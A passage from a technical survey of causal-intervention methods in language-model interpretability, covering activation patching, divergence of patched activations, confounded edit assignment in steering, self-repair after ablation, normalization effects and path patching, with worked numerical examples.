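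The reply's criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. The experiment searched for each direction using a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. Each direction only had to fit the uninteresting algorithm "give the source's answer", and there was no reason to expect it to work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

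Makelov and colleagues published the conference version after the reply, and Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined them as a co-author. They kept the main finding and the term "illusion", but added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They recommended searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at the same token, and checking more than the final output.

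Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to describe the MLP as inactive or as containing two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot conclusively rule out cancellation, but they consider it less likely. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The result with random weights is better evidence because it shows that the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

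Grant and colleagues show that cancellation would also make patches to single neurons misleading. In their example,

$$Y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4,$$

and h₁ equals h₂ on every input. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), where Y is 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), where Y is −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), so Y becomes −1, the same as in the source. Yet the source gets that output from h₃ and h₄, while h₁ and h₂ cancel. Grant and colleagues also think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

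In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree with Makelov and colleagues that a successful edit through a previously unused route does not identify the natural mechanism. They add that the edited feature may still be useful for controlling the model. Their conclusion is compatible with the reply's view that the effect is real. The patch shows what would happen if z changed while w stayed fixed, but to learn how the model normally computes its answer, we also need to know whether z ever changes in that way.

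### How patches create unnatural activations

The pair (0, 1) never occurs naturally in the three-neuron network. Grant and colleagues call such activations divergent and prove that patching individual coordinates will produce them in most cases. Suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre. Measured from the centre, let the source be (r, 0) and the base (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

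$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

The patched activation is therefore about 41% farther from the centre than any natural one. A box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex shape that avoids this problem for every patch, because it contains every combination of its coordinates' values.

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods:

- **Adding a difference of means.** They tested 100 contexts at four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over all layers.
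- **Rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder.** They compared 2,000 rebuilt vectors from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
- **Boundless distributed alignment search.** This version of the search also learns how many dimensions to patch. They tested 1,000 patched vectors in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the vectors in one set would have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. The autoencoder's activations diverged even though nobody had changed a feature, so that divergence came entirely from errors in rebuilding the activations. They stress that divergence alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

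### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computations. Setting h₁ to 100 in the three-neuron network would be very unnatural but wouldn't change Y. Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that the network uses. Suppose two features are both 1 on some inputs and both 5 on all others, and later layers use only the sign of the second feature. Copying the second feature from an input where both are 1 to an input where both are 5 gives the pair (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

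Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A large change in h₁ is harmless for a claim about Y but not for one about how active h₁ normally is. Researchers may even want to produce such a change to test whether it affects later layers.

Divergence is more worrying when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is silent on natural activations but affects the output after an edit. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a to d, and three neurons:

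$$g_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5),$$

$$g_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5), \qquad g_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d).$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three neurons is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural activation vectors. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B vectors is supposed to turn them into class A:

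| Activations (a, b, c, d) | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds on both class B vectors, but on (0, 0, 1, 0) it works entirely through g₃, which is inactive on every natural input. If X is the whole activation vector, this does not violate I3, because g₃ depends on X and so lies on the causal path from X to Y. However, it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses g₃ to recognize class A. The patch along (1, 1)/√2 does violate I3 when X is h₁, because the dormant neuron h₂ is not downstream of h₁.

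Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited vector to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class A vectors. For (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), this point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three neurons are inactive and the network no longer outputs class A. Grant and colleagues take this loss of the effect as confirmation that the divergence caused it. But the other edited vector moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it had activated only g₁, as a natural class A vector does. In this example, the check removes both an effect that used a normal pathway and one that used a hidden pathway.

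A hidden pathway may also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third class, C, and a context value k. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the scores are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and k − 0.5 for C, and ties go to A. If k is 0, the network chooses A, as the researcher intended. If k is 0.9, the network chooses C, which scores 0.4 but would have scored −0.1 without the edit. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts where k is small would miss this side effect.

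### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second goal to distributed alignment search. For each patch, they find natural activations that already have the feature values the patched activation should have, and average them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the patched activation, the additional loss is

$$L_{\text{natural}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\ h^*).$$

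The loss is lower when the two vectors are close together and point in similar directions. The search minimizes its usual loss plus ε times this loss, where ε sets the weight on naturalness. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a version that penalizes divergence only along the directions that encode the features. The test network sorted artificial activations into ten classes using two features and ignored 16 dimensions of noise. They trained one search only to produce the right outputs and another only to keep the features natural:

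| Goal of the search | Earth mover's distance along the features | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Natural features | 0.007 | 99.88% |

Both searches found patches that almost always worked, but the second reduced the divergence by more than three quarters. When Grant and colleagues trained the search on one group of four classes and tested it on a different group, the naturalness loss also gave higher accuracy than the usual loss. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

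These results come from a simple artificial task, and the loss penalizes harmless as well as harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. For example, if the output of the three-neuron network were 200h₂ + h₃, raising the dormant neuron by only 0.01 would change Y from −1 to 1.

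## Fourth clause: is the edit independent of the output's other causes?

For activation edits, I4 concerns how researchers assign edits to prompts, such as which source they pair with which base, or which prompts they steer and how strongly. They rarely discuss this assignment because they choose the edits themselves and nothing outside the experiment seems to interfere. But a freely chosen edit can still be correlated with another cause of the output. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an experimenter chooses how to set a barometer but matches the setting to the air pressure, which also affects the weather.

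As in the toy network, I4 holds trivially on a single prompt. Across a set of prompts, Y's other causes vary, and the edits may vary with them.

### The matched-pair calculation

Suppose that Y is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Let u be 1 if the subject of the prompt is plural and −1 if it is singular, with both equally common. One attention head carries this information to the output (X), and the rest of the network carries it by another route (Z). In an ordinary run, X and Z both equal u:

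$$Y = 2X + 3Z = 5u.$$

The true effect of X is 2 per unit. A researcher patches the head, always choosing a source prompt whose subject has the opposite number. X becomes −u, Z stays at u, and Y is −2u + 3u = u. The possible combinations of base and source are:

| Base | Source | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Plural | Singular | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singular | Plural | 1 | −1 | −1 |
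| Singular | Singular | −1 | −1 | −5 |

With opposite sources, only the two middle rows occur. Y is −1 when X is 1, and 1 when X is −1, so the slope across the patched runs is −1. The researcher would conclude that the head pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

If the researcher draws sources at random, all four rows are equally common. Y then averages 2 when X is 1 and −2 when X is −1, which gives the correct slope of 2. Comparing each patched run with the unedited run on the same prompt also works, even with opposite sources. On a plural prompt, the patch lowers X by 2 and Y by 4, from 5 to 1, so the slope is again 2.

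More generally, the slope is 2 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the patched value and Z across the prompts. Even a partial imbalance can mislead, because if five sixths of the sources are opposites, ρ is −2/3, the slope is 0, and the head appears to have no effect.

The patch satisfies I3 because it never changes Z. The value it writes is only correlated with Z. If the patch also copied Z from the source, it would violate I3, and Y on a plural prompt would fall from 5 to −5. Comparing the patched run with the unedited run would then give an estimated effect of 5 per unit, so this comparison corrects for a failure of I4 but not of I3. A steering vector from a contaminated contrast set is also a problem for I3, since it changes the unwanted feature on every prompt.

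### When the effect depends on the prompt

Suppose that X and Z interact:

$$Y = 2X + 3Z + XZ.$$

The effect of X is now 2 + Z per unit, which is 3 on plural prompts and 1 on singular ones. Comparing each prompt with its own unedited run still gives the correct effect for that prompt. The average effect is 2 if half the prompts are plural and 2.6 if 80% are. I4 holds in each comparison, but the average applies only to the matched pairs the researcher used.

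Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such interactions in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 pairs of sentences from the indirect object identification task. One sentence in each pair repeated a name, as the task requires, and the other did not. Copying the output of one name mover head from the first sentence into the second raised the logit difference by 2.575. Copying in the opposite direction, which removes the head's normal contribution from the first sentence, lowered it by only 0.294. Both are correct measurements of the head's effect, but the rest of the network was processing a different sentence in each case.

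The choice of sentence pairs also changes which heads look important. When the only difference between the two sentences was that the names were swapped, the two directions of patching ranked the heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.919. When one sentence had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both sentences, so it barely tests the heads that help detect the repetition. One of these heads ranked second with the other pairs but was outside the top 26 with swapped names.

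Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablation and patching support claims about average effects over a set of prompts, but that a claim about one particular prompt needs stronger evidence. For an edit to raw activations, a researcher can usually get that evidence by running the prompt with and without the edit, so their warning matters more for prompts and edits that nobody has run.

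### Minimal pairs

In minimal-pair patching, the source and base differ in one property, so the source is the opposite of the base by design. I4 therefore fails for any comparison among the patched runs alone. The usual score avoids this problem because it includes the unedited runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{base}}}{Y_{\text{source}} - Y_{\text{base}}}.$$

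In the example without interaction, a singular base and a plural source give (−1 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.4, which is the head's correct share, 2 of the 5 units. The failure occurs again if someone discards the unedited runs and plots the output against the patched value.

Random sources are the other repair, but some of them will have the same value of X as the base, and those patches change nothing. It is tempting to discard them, which brings the correlation back. If a feature has k equally common values and the researcher draws the source's value at random from the other k − 1, the correlation between the patched value and the base's own value is −1/(k − 1). The slope in the example becomes

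$$2 - \frac{3}{k-1},$$

which is −1 for two values and 1.5 for seven. A researcher who discards these pairs should therefore compare each remaining run with its own unedited run.

### Random sources and causal scrubbing

Resampling from unrelated prompts works like the randomizing device that sets the barometer. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* builds a general test on this kind of resampling. Researchers state a hypothesis about what each part of a network represents and which parts don't matter. The method then replaces activations in every way the hypothesis permits and measures how well the network still performs.

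Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A of the network represents whether the first number is greater than 3, while part C is irrelevant. On the base input (5, 6, 7), the method replaces C's activation with the one it has on an input drawn at random from the whole dataset. It replaces A's activation with the one it has on a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4). It repeats this backwards through the network, so it intervenes on every connection, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

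Redwood Research uses random inputs for much the same reason that Woodward requires I4. The replacement keeps the usual distribution of C's activations but breaks any link between C and the right answer for the current input, so I4 holds for C. For A, the new activation deliberately depends on one property of the base input, so I4 fails across the whole dataset but holds among inputs with the same value of that property. Medical researchers do something similar when they randomize patients separately within each age group.

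The test can't show which of two properties A represents if they always occur together in the dataset. Suppose an input's third number is even exactly when its first number is greater than 3. Each permitted source for A then agrees with the base on both properties. A dataset in which the two properties vary separately would fix this problem, but Redwood Research acknowledges that the method doesn't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

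The method also uses the same random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed into one node. Suppose two such parts, X₁ and X₂, both carry u, and Y = 2X₁ + 3X₂. Because they share an input, X₁ always equals X₂, so the slope of Y against X₁ is 5 instead of 2. This is fine for testing whether the two parts matter together, but measuring the effect of X₁ alone requires a separate random input for each part.

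*Certified Interventional Fidelity* builds independence into the quantity it estimates. It defines a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs, D, and a stated distribution of edits, Π, drawn independently:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,i)\,\sim\, D \times \Pi}\,[\text{score}(x, i)].$$

Researchers often depart from Π partway through because they notice a failure and try more edits like the one that failed. I4 still holds if that choice depends only on earlier results and not on the current prompt, but the plain average is then taken over a different mix of edits from the one in Π. Suppose Π contains two kinds of edit in equal numbers, scoring 0.9 and 0.5, so that θ is 0.7. If 80% of the edits tried are of the second kind, the plain average is 0.58. Weighting each result by its intended frequency divided by its actual frequency (2.5 for the first kind and 0.625 for the second)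 brings the average back to 0.7.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They added a refusal vector v only when a detector fired:

$$h := h + f(h)\,\alpha v.$$

The detector f compares the activation with a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. It is 1 if their similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Two of them refused these shares:

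| Model | Prompts | Never steered | Always steered | Steered if detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | Harmful | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% |
| | Harmless | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| | Harmless | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

I4 fails in the last column because steering is correlated with harmfulness, which also makes the model refuse by other routes. Someone who saw only that column might credit steering with the 32B model's gap of 83.5 percentage points between harmful and harmless prompts, but conditional steering raised refusals on the harmful prompts by only 6.0 points. For the 1.8B model, the gap is 88.5 points and the increase is 44.9. Lee and colleagues report the unsteered rates, which allow the right comparison, and their practical goal requires steering to depend on harmfulness.

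The simplest fix is to run every prompt both with and without steering. If that takes too much compute, one can decide at random whether to steer each time the detector fires. Both methods measure the effect only on prompts that set off the detector, and the effect on other prompts may be very different. In the 1.8B model, steering every prompt raised refusals by 54.2 points on harmful prompts and 96.4 on harmless ones, partly because the model already refused many of the harmful ones.

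Other rules vary the sign or strength of the edit. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering in the negative direction if the model seems to be processing a valid argument, and in the positive direction otherwise. This has the same structure as patching from opposite sources. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the largest strength that keeps each activation within the normal range for the target behaviour. The strength then depends on the prompt's activations, so a graph of output against strength that pools prompts mixes the effect of steering with differences between the prompts.

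*GAPS* (2026) surveys some methods that decide again at each step of the answer whether to steer. Once steering has changed a word, the steered and unsteered runs contain different text, and the detector may respond to that difference. Comparing the two complete answers still gives the effect of the whole rule on that prompt. To find the effect of steering at one step, the researcher has to give both runs the same text up to that point.

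*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) avoids the problem by taking one direction from 200 questions and applying it at the same 20 strengths to each of 617 others. The strength of the edit is therefore independent of everything about the question. In Qwen2-7B, the result differed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extreme strengths, compared with −0.8 for a random direction.

### Strength tuned on the output

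A researcher may instead adjust the strength for each prompt by looking at the output. Suppose that z stands for everything else about the prompt that affects Y, and that

$$Y = z + 2\alpha.$$

The researcher raises the strength α on each prompt until Y reaches 10. This takes strengths of 4, 3 and 2 on prompts where z is 2, 4 and 6. Since Y is 10 on all of them, strength seems to make no difference when the prompts are compared with each other. I4 fails because z affects the trial outputs, which the researcher uses to set α. Compared with each prompt's own unedited run, Y increases by 8, 6 and 4, which is 2 per unit of strength in each case.

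That repair is not enough when the model samples its words at random. Suppose steering does nothing and each answer has a 50% chance of success. If the researcher tries five strengths on a prompt and keeps the best answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1/2)⁵, so steering appears to raise the success rate from 50% to about 97%. The random draw behind each answer is another cause of Y, and the choice of strength depends on it, so I4 fails even on a single prompt. Generating a new answer at the chosen strength restores independence from that draw.

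Researchers more often tune one strength per concept than one per prompt. I4 then holds across the prompts for that concept, but the score is too favourable if they use the same answers to choose the strength and to compute the score. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) avoids this by choosing the strength on five instructions per concept and reporting the score on five others. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) warns that choosing the best strength for each concept can still hide how sensitive a method is to strength.

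Tuning each feature's strength separately can also make features harder to compare. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes taking the 40 out of 1,000 features that most strongly produced a behaviour and giving each the highest strength that kept incoherence at or below 10%. A feature may then have a higher misalignment score because it has more effect per unit, or only because the model stays coherent at higher strengths. Testing all the features at several shared strengths would separate these explanations.

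### Edits learned by optimizing the outcome

Training a direction on the outcome, as in distributed alignment search and similar methods, does not violate I4 if researchers apply the same direction to every prompt, because the direction then doesn't vary with the prompt. The direction may overfit, but testing it on new prompts will usually reveal this.

Choosing a component for its measured effect carries the same risk. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered and the errors in measuring their effects followed a bell curve, the largest apparent effect would still be about 2.6 times the typical error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a selected head on data not used to select it and comparing it with random heads, including some from the same layer.

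Testing on new prompts is not enough when the method learns a rule that chooses a different edit for each prompt. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose where and along which directions to patch Llama 3 8B. Given the target "country", the base prompt "Vienna is in" and a source prompt that mentions Paris, the patch should change the answer to "France". If the base prompt is about Vienna's language instead, the patch for the same target should leave the answer unchanged. A good score on both tasks is supposed to show that the patch isolates the country from other facts about the city.

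Sun and colleagues noticed that the second network could score well without isolating anything. It could patch an effective location when the prompt's question was about the target and otherwise do nothing. This violates I4 because the decision to patch depends on the question, which also affects the answer. The trick would work just as well on new prompts, so it isn't overfitting. Comparison with unedited runs wouldn't expose it either, since the answer to the language question stays the same only because the network makes no patch for that question.

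To prevent this, they kept the second network from reading the part of the base prompt that specifies the attribute. With this restriction, the method averaged 84.7 on the benchmark, compared with 76.0 for the best earlier method. A more direct check would apply the patch that the network selects for the country question, unchanged, to the language question. If the patch isolates the country, Vienna's language should stay the same.

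## Compensation and rescaling after the edit

Ablating an attention head that plainly supports the right answer can leave the answer almost unchanged, because later components compensate for the loss. Normalization can have a similar effect, since shrinking one part of the residual stream enlarges the rest. These side effects usually don't violate I3, even though the researcher edited one thing and several others changed. I3 restricts only the routes that bypass X, and the other changes usually happen because X changed.

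### A cause with no total effect

Suppose that one head writes X to the output, and that a later head B makes up any shortfall below 1:

$$B = \max(0,\ 1 - X), \qquad Y = X + B.$$

| Edit | X | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set X to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set X to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect of ablating X on Y is zero, but the direct effect is to lower Y by 1. The ablation still meets all four clauses, because the code does not edit B, which changes only in response to X. On Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y relative to these variables, because changing X changes Y while another intervention holds B at 0.

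If the code had set B to 1 directly, the second row would look the same, but the edit would violate I3. Setting X back to 1 distinguishes the two cases, because B returns to 0 if it was responding to X and stays at 1 if the code had set it.

The names of these effects vary between papers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the "indirect effect" of a component as the change in the output when a researcher gives the component another value and lets the rest of the network respond. Here, this is called the component's total effect on Y. It is indirect only relative to the input, whose influence passes through the component.

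### Self-repair in language models

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this problem in the circuit for indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2. Three name mover heads seemed to produce the answer, but replacing the activations of all three with averages lowered the logit difference by only 5%. After the replacement, eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, supported the right name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units and so rewards redundancy.

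*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since the loss might also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally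 lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the effect by ablating single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads of several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

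In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the repair into parts that add up exactly. If D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, the fall in the logit difference is

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

R is the repair from copy-suppression heads. These heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give, and they lower it less when the signal weakens. B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97, including 0.32 from R and 0.51 from B.

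They then compared six Pythia models, removing a similar direct contribution from each. They also repeated the ablation while holding the main responding heads at their ordinary outputs. Three of the models gave these results:

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in Y | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
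| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better with the heads ablated, but lost almost all of their contribution when the responders could not react. The largest model lost about two thirds of the contribution even when every component could react. Gupta and colleagues found the same overall trend when they reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of ablating them. The evidence comes from one templated task, so it doesn't establish that larger models repair themselves less in general. But it does show that ablation can give very different results in two models whose heads contribute equally.

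### Backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda describe a form of self-repair in which a later component stops cancelling part of an earlier one's output, although the term suggests that a spare component switches on, as B does in the example. Suppose that one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 0.7 of it, so that the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the first component's direct effect is 1. They traced much of the repair in final MLP layers to small sets of neurons that often behaved like this, though the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

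Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the usual explanation. In their experiments with true and false statements, 52 of the 68 neurons and directions that responded roughly linearly to the dose were "counterweights", which oppose the ablated neuron's signal. The other 16 were "relays", which pass it on.

A linear response alone would not distinguish a counterweight from a silent backup. In the example, B contributes nothing before the edit, yet it also rises in a straight line as X falls from 1 to 0. Ahmad and colleagues provide better evidence because they also measured contributions in the unedited models. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the margin for the right verdict by 5.7 before any edit and raised it by 8.7 after a strong one. However, they chose candidates whose output weights clearly favoured or opposed words about truth, which may have made counterweights easier to find than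 silent backups.

The heads that Wang and colleagues called backups do not all behave the same way. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, three of them have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Another lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are removed.

Researchers can overlook a truly silent backup entirely. Gong and colleagues prove that it can match an irrelevant component in its activation, in the output's sensitivity to it and in the effect of ablating it alone. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. With three name movers removed from GPT-2, it ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the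 best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

I3 allows both backups and counterweights because both respond to X. The difference matters when describing the intact model, because a counterweight already affects the answer there and a silent backup does not.

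### When normalization changes the rest of the vector

Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it rescales the vector to a standard size. In a simplified version, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If we set the 3 to zero before rescaling, the length falls to 4 and the result is (0, 1). The second entry of the result rises from 0.8 to 1, even though we edited only the first entry.

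Mechanistic Validity, an online collection of tests for claims about circuits, suggests that zero ablation could be a faulty intervention because its extreme value may trigger non-linear steps downstream, such as normalization and softmax, "that constitute a confounding path".

If X is the first entry before normalization, the suggestion is wrong. The edit changes X, which changes the length, which in turn changes Y, so the length is on the path from X to Y and is not a confounder. The original second entry, 4, affects Y by a route that avoids X, but the edit does not change it.

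The suggestion is right if X is the first entry after normalization. Let Y be the sum of the two normalized entries:

| Edit | Normalized vector | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 |
| First entry set to 0 before normalization | (0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry set to 0 after normalization | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The last edit changes X from 0.6 to 0 and nothing else, so it correctly shows that X contributes 0.6. The edit before normalization also sets X to 0, but it raises the second entry by a route that does not go through X. This violates I3 and makes X's contribution look like 0.4.

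Rescaling also occurs with other kinds of ablation besides zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head contributed most. The scaling factor decreased on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampling. Switching from zero to mean ablation may give X a more natural value, but it doesn't remove the path through the length.

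Even a small change in length can hide much of a head's contribution. If S is the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later head or MLP responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale has offset more than a third of the loss, because it enlarges everything else that supports the token.

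Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, averaged over many layers, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where it matters most. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the response they measured. The figures don't conflict, because deleting a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream vector, while Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal of one or two neurons to that of the opposite statement, which need not shorten it.

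### Softmax attention

An attention head passes its scores for the earlier tokens through a softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Blocking the first token's score changes them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

Whether the edit counts as an ideal intervention depends on the choice of X, as it does for normalization. If X is the first token's score, the rise in the other two weights is part of the effect of X. If X is the first token's weight, the edit violates I3 because it changes two other causes of Y by a route that does not go through X. Setting that weight to zero after the softmax avoids this violation because it leaves the other two weights unchanged, giving 0, 0.25 and 0.25, although the weights no longer sum to 1.

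A researcher can also take the whole pattern of attention weights as X. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes an ablation that replaces all of a head's weights after the softmax with equal weights on every token up to the current position. The weights still sum to 1 but no longer depend on the text's content.

### Path patching

To measure a direct effect, a researcher has to stop other components from responding. Path patching does this by restricting the routes through which a replacement can affect the outcome, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes it. Wang and colleagues developed a version of it to find which heads influence which later components. For a head h and a later component R, it works as follows:

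1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with h replaced by its value from the second prompt. Hold all other attention heads at their original outputs, and record what R receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give R the recorded input, and let everything after R respond as usual.

In the example where Y = X + B, we can send the ablated value of X along either path or both:

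| Where X appears as 0 | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 1 |
| Only on the direct path to Y | 0 | 0 |
| Only on the path to B | 1 | 2 |
| On both paths | 1 | 1 |

The direct path lowers Y by 1 and the path through B raises it by 1, which is why ordinary ablation finds nothing.

Wang and colleagues patched only the paths from each head to the logits, and found the three name movers and two heads that lower the correct name's score. They let the MLPs respond, so they count an effect as "direct" if it doesn't pass through another attention head. Rushing and Nanda also hold the later MLPs fixed, so the two methods can assign the same head different direct effects, as Woodward's account would lead us to expect, since it defines directness relative to a set of variables. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general way to state and test claims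 about which paths carry a behaviour.

Holding variables fixed removes ordinary effects along with compensation. If B = X and Y = B, then X completely determines Y, but X has no effect on Y when B is held fixed. Similarly, a head whose output needs processing by a later layer will look useless if that layer is held fixed.

Freezing also creates combinations of values that the network never produces on its own. In the example, X and B are never both 0 without freezing. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization factor, or using path patching, to limit how far an ablation takes the model from its usual state. Freezing the factor stops the rest of the vector from growing. But freezing the length at 5 after zeroing the first entry of (3, 4) gives (0, 0.8), which the normalization step could never produce by itself.

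Holding fixed only some of the components that respond to an edit may not isolate its direct effect. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues held the backups and suppressors at their ordinary outputs and removed a contribution of 0.89 to the logit difference, which then fell by 1.77. The components still free to respond must, on balance, have made the drop larger.

### Overdetermined causes

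Some redundant causes remain hidden even when everything else is frozen. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example of overdetermination from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

For two components, let

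$$Y = \max(A_1,\ A_2),$$

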